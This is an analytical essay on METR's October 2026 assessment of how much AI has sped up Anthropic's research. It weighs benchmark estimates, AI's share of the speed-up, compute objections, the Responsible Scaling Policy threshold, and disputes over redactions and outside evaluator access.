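The work behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lasted from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's rate of progress had risen, how much of any rise was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck would prevent it from rising further. A summary of the data METR received appears in a long commentary by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The data included:

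- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts agents had spent on them
- past improvements in algorithms, data efficiency and the use of chips
- figures for training compute in many areas
- headcount, and which members of staff had contributed to which advances
- staff surveys, counts of merged code and spending on agents
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded the most sensitive topics

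METR worked only from records and interviews. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them. It worked closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the results. Their help probably prevented many misunderstandings, but it made METR more dependent on the company it was assessing. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it free use of their models.

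### How large the acceleration is

METR's main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models therefore gained about as much in one year as in the previous two, from October 2023 to October 2025, according to a passage of METR's report in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

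METR also gave a broader judgement that draws on evidence the public can't see. Most of the team thought that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

The table adds figures from Anthropic's system cards (the technical reports it publishes with new models), as given by thezvi and by Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also includes two checks from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) on METR's result.

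| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis, which adds newer unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

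The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 by changing its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. To see why this assumption matters, suppose Anthropic's models took 18 months to progress from easy tests to medium ones, then 12 months to progress from medium tests to hard ones. If the two steps are equally large, progress became 1.5 times as fast. If the second step is 1.5 times as large as the first, progress became 2.25 times as fast. If it is only two-thirds as large, progress did not speed up.

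The estimated speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR warned that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025. If its normal pace was 25% faster than its pace in the baseline period, the factor falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. The drop to 1.4 when other companies' models are included also suggests a slow baseline. Some of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore have been catching up, since a company that has fallen behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that already work elsewhere.

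METR's estimate also draws on three unreleased models, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Including these models explains why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card, and makes a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. With public models alone, thezvi notes, one could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off leap and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

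A small error in the scores of these last models would change the result. Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year and then rose by 28.5 points in a year, which is 1.9 times the old pace. If the final score were three points too high, the true gain would be 25.5 points, or 1.7 times the old pace.

The index consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR said this might overstate the improvement, because models may be gaining less on "messy" tasks that are hard to define. The result is therefore much better evidence of a speed-up in the coding and mathematical skills of Anthropic's models than of a speed-up in their research skill as a whole.

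Even with these problems, every estimate in the table is above 1. Some acceleration at Anthropic is therefore likely, but the data can't distinguish a factor of 1.4 from one of 2. By thezvi's account, METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That makes it less likely that METR found a doubling because it was looking for one.

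### From a faster pace to AI as its cause

METR first considered whether faster growth in training compute had caused the acceleration, and is confident that it had not. A rough calculation shows why. By Ho and colleagues' figures, growth in training compute normally adds 0.27 a year to their capability score, and better methods add 0.297. For compute alone to make the total rise 1.9 times as fast, it would have to add 0.78 a year. Training compute would then have to grow about a hundredfold in a year instead of fivefold, which anyone with access to the company's compute figures would notice.

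The calculation also implies that research must more than double its speed for the index to rise twice as fast. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, everything else that improves models would have to progress about 2.7 times as fast for the index to rise 1.9 times as fast.

Even with training compute ruled out, the speed-up could have come from AI, hiring, better management, new sources of data or luck in finding a good method, among other possibilities. METR had figures on headcount and on who was credited with particular advances. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

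METR concluded that other causes probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. The 80% is METR's subjective estimate, has substantial uncertainty, and is not derived from a published calculation. The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace.

One interpretation of the figure treats the acceleration as the product of two factors. AI then made progress 1.9^0.8 = 1.67 times as fast, and everything else made it 1.9^0.2 = 1.14 times as fast. On this reading, Anthropic would have progressed 14% faster than before even without the additional help from AI.

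METR's main estimate describes the whole period since October 2025 with one faster rate, but AI's share of the acceleration grew during that period. If AI accounted for only 30% of it at the start, other causes would have made progress 1.9^0.7 = 1.57 times as fast in late 2025, and only 1.14 times as fast a year later. Either those causes faded just as AI replaced them, or the pace was still rising and the single rate hides the increase. In the second case, the pace in October 2026 would be higher than the average for the year. With so few models, it is hard to tell from the data which happened.

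### The objection about compute for research

Another objection concerns compute for experiments, which METR's point about training compute doesn't cover. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing their ideas. Some of the progress credited to AI would then come from the added compute. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this lowers AI's share from 80% to under 50%.

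The argument uses Greenblatt's formula, with its weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If AI multiplies research labour by u, and the company raises its R&D compute by the same factor, progress becomes

u^0.55 × u^0.45 = u

times as fast. Labour contributes 55% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying this to METR's estimate gives 0.55 × 80% = 44%. A much smaller uplift is also enough to explain the facts. To make progress 1.67 times as fast with fixed R&D compute, AI would have to multiply labour by about 2.5. If compute grows in proportion, an uplift of 1.67 will do.

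Tadepalli infers the growth in R&D compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the objection depends on that inference. Anthropic may have been unable to get enough chips, or may have used them to serve customers. Also, if AI was the reason for buying the compute, the purchase was one of AI's effects, and the 80% figure does not measure AI's total effect.

When the effects of two inputs depend on each other, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose AI doubles research labour and the company doubles its R&D compute, so progress becomes twice as fast. Without the AI, progress would be 2^0.45 = 1.37 times as fast as before, so AI is responsible for 63% of the gain. Without the added compute, it would be 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast, so compute is responsible for 54%. The two shares add up to 117% because some of the gain requires both.

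The distinction matters for both policy and forecasts. Tadepalli thinks the calculation supports regulations that restrict R&D compute, because they would slow progress even if AI tools kept improving. If a doubled pace depends on buying ever more compute for experiments, the feedback loop is weaker than METR's 80% suggests and could fade when the supply of chips stops growing.

### How twelvefold researchers fit a twofold company

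Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than METR found. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

Amdahl's law shows how both numbers could be true. Let p be the share of pace-setting work that AI speeds up, where pace-setting work means the tasks and waiting that determine how soon a better model is ready. A twelvefold speed-up of that share gives an overall factor of 1.9 if

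1 / ((1 − p) + p/12) = 1.9.

Solving for p gives (1 − 1/1.9) / (1 − 1/12) = 0.52, so AI would have to affect only about half of the pace-setting work. The other half might be waiting for training runs, interpreting results and deciding what to try next.

The same calculation works for smaller speed-ups, which are more plausible because people often overestimate their gains. For example, the models Kwa applied to Anthropic's merged code imply a researcher uplift of more than 2.

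| Speed-up of the affected work | Share of work affected, if the overall factor is 1.9 | Ceiling if that share doesn't grow |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 71% | 3.5 |
| 6 times | 57% | 2.3 |
| 12 times | 52% | 2.1 |

The last column reverses the usual reading of the polls, because a larger reported gain leaves less room for faster agents to help. If the staff are right about the twelvefold gain, AI has already provided nearly all the speed-up it can in the half of the work it affects, and even infinitely fast agents could raise the overall factor only from 1.9 to 2.1. Further acceleration would require AI to take over other parts of the work. If the staff are exaggerating, AI affects more of the work and faster agents could still help a great deal.

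The agreement between 12 and 1.9 isn't evidence for either number, since some value of p will reconcile 1.9 with any larger speed-up. The right value of p is also uncertain. If research had to become 2.7 times as fast to offset unchanged growth in training compute, a twelvefold speed-up would have to cover 69% of research. Greenblatt's formula makes the polls harder to believe, because with R&D compute held fixed, a twelvefold gain in labour would make research 12^0.55 = 3.9 times as fast, which is more than the required 1.9 or 2.7.

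### The missing bottlenecks

METR looked for limits that might stop Anthropic's progress within the next twelve months. It considered algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck. But it had little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

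METR saw nothing that would prevent further progress, but that finding is limited evidence against the compute view, which predicts only that the acceleration will fade. More relevantly, METR also saw no strong diminishing returns. It took this to mean a significant risk of even faster acceleration, but allowed that it might have missed something important. Anthropic was expanding quickly throughout the assessment, which would make a shortage of chips for experiments harder to see than at a company that had stopped growing.

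Some readers drew much bolder conclusions. According to thezvi, a naive extrapolation suggests that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Benjamin Todd extrapolated the rising share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027 and that the research would be nearly fully automated perhaps at the end of 2027. Both extrapolations assume that AI will master the remaining work as easily as it did the earlier work. METR found that AI still mostly assists human researchers. KSL adds that Anthropic's researchers did report "signs of life" that AI could soon make major contributions by itself. However, these early signs don't provide a rate to extrapolate from.

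### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of powerful models, sets an early-warning threshold for AI R&D. Roughly, the company would cross it by making two years' progress in one. The threshold is about acceleration, so Anthropic could cross it while people still directed all the research.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. It estimated the speed-up at just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated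 that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. That criticism is fair even if every sentence in the report was accurate, because a reader told only that the factor was below 2 could reasonably have thought it was 1.3. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the 186-page report, nevertheless credits Anthropic with disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to.

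Assessors disagree about how firmly to say that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, saying it looked as if Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, gave no verdict but said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

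Whether AI research has sped up enough to meet the threshold depends partly on whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only the part AI causes. If it counts all acceleration, METR's figure of 1.9 is about as close to 2 as anyone could measure. If it counts only AI's part, and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI's factor is only about 1.67. At that share, AI alone would double the pace only if the overall factor were 2^(1/0.8), or about 2.4, which is within METR's range. People also used some AI before October 2025, so AI's contribution would be slightly larger if measured against no AI at all.

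If a threshold ignored the cause of the speed-up, progress could easily cross it for reasons other than AI. The pace of Epoch's public index also nearly doubled in 2024, when AI tools gave researchers little help. But a threshold that counts only AI's contribution requires estimating how much of the speed-up AI caused, and even METR could only guess at that.

In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked that AI progress could accelerate substantially before AI could do all the research. Six months later, METR described almost exactly that situation, with people still in charge and progress on gradable tasks about twice as fast. A company that waits until research is fully automated to worry about the pace of AI progress may therefore start too late.

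### The argument over redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted, and indicate which findings relied on that material.

McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

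METR did not endorse this reasoning, and said the public had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Brinsa's criticism is sharper. He argues that if a model helps build its successor, oversight has to happen between an advance inside the company and its disclosure. A reader who learns about Model 4 only after it has helped train the next model is too late to influence the decision to use it that way. thezvi considered the redactions acceptable in exchange for the assessment, but thought the US Congress should still see the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

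Anthropic's argument is strongest for details of its methods. A training technique that doubled efficiency would be valuable to any rival, and outsiders don't need to know how it works to judge whether progress has sped up. The argument is weaker for totals, such as yearly growth in R&D compute. Outsiders could use that figure to check whether Tadepalli's objection is right without learning how Anthropic trains its models. Competitors would learn something about the company's strategy, but much less than they would from the details of a training technique.

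In early November, Anthropic was also planning to list on the stock market later that month, in what KSL said could be the largest initial public offering ever. A company about to go public has reasons to let investors hear that its research is accelerating, and to keep the explanation from competitors. The published report serves both interests. But it contradicts the impression left by Anthropic's August report, and it appeared two months after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The listing is therefore a reason to want the evidence, but it doesn't justify assuming that METR's conclusion is wrong.

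The redacted evidence could make the case stronger or weaker than the public one. thezvi reads METR as implying that the benchmark analysis is only the part it was allowed to publish and that a stronger case exists. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. A well-informed outsider who saw everything might therefore end up further from METR's estimate, in either direction.

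### What outsiders can check

People outside Anthropic can test parts of the benchmark result. If the company releases Models 2, 3 and 4, independent testers can check whether they score as highly as they do on Anthropic's index. Outsiders can also repeat the analysis with public models and different assumptions about difficulty. Neither check would show how much of the acceleration came from AI, because measuring that requires internal records of staff, experiments and compute.

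Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators a permanent place inside the leading laboratories, and named METR as a suitable one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. METR's assessment of Anthropic began before Amodei's proposal and is separate from it, but McCandlish called the assessment a good illustration of why evaluators are useful.

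Permanent access would solve some of the problems METR faced. Evaluators who stayed for years could record their expectations before each new model arrived, run their own tests on unreleased models and follow changes in R&D compute as they happened. If several laboratories allowed this, evaluators could also find out whether the acceleration extends beyond Anthropic. But outsiders would be little better off if evaluators needed the company's permission to publish what they saw. METR already saw far more than it could publish. Any agreement would therefore also have to specify which figures the company may not withhold, such as the growth of R&D compute and the scores of models its staff already use.
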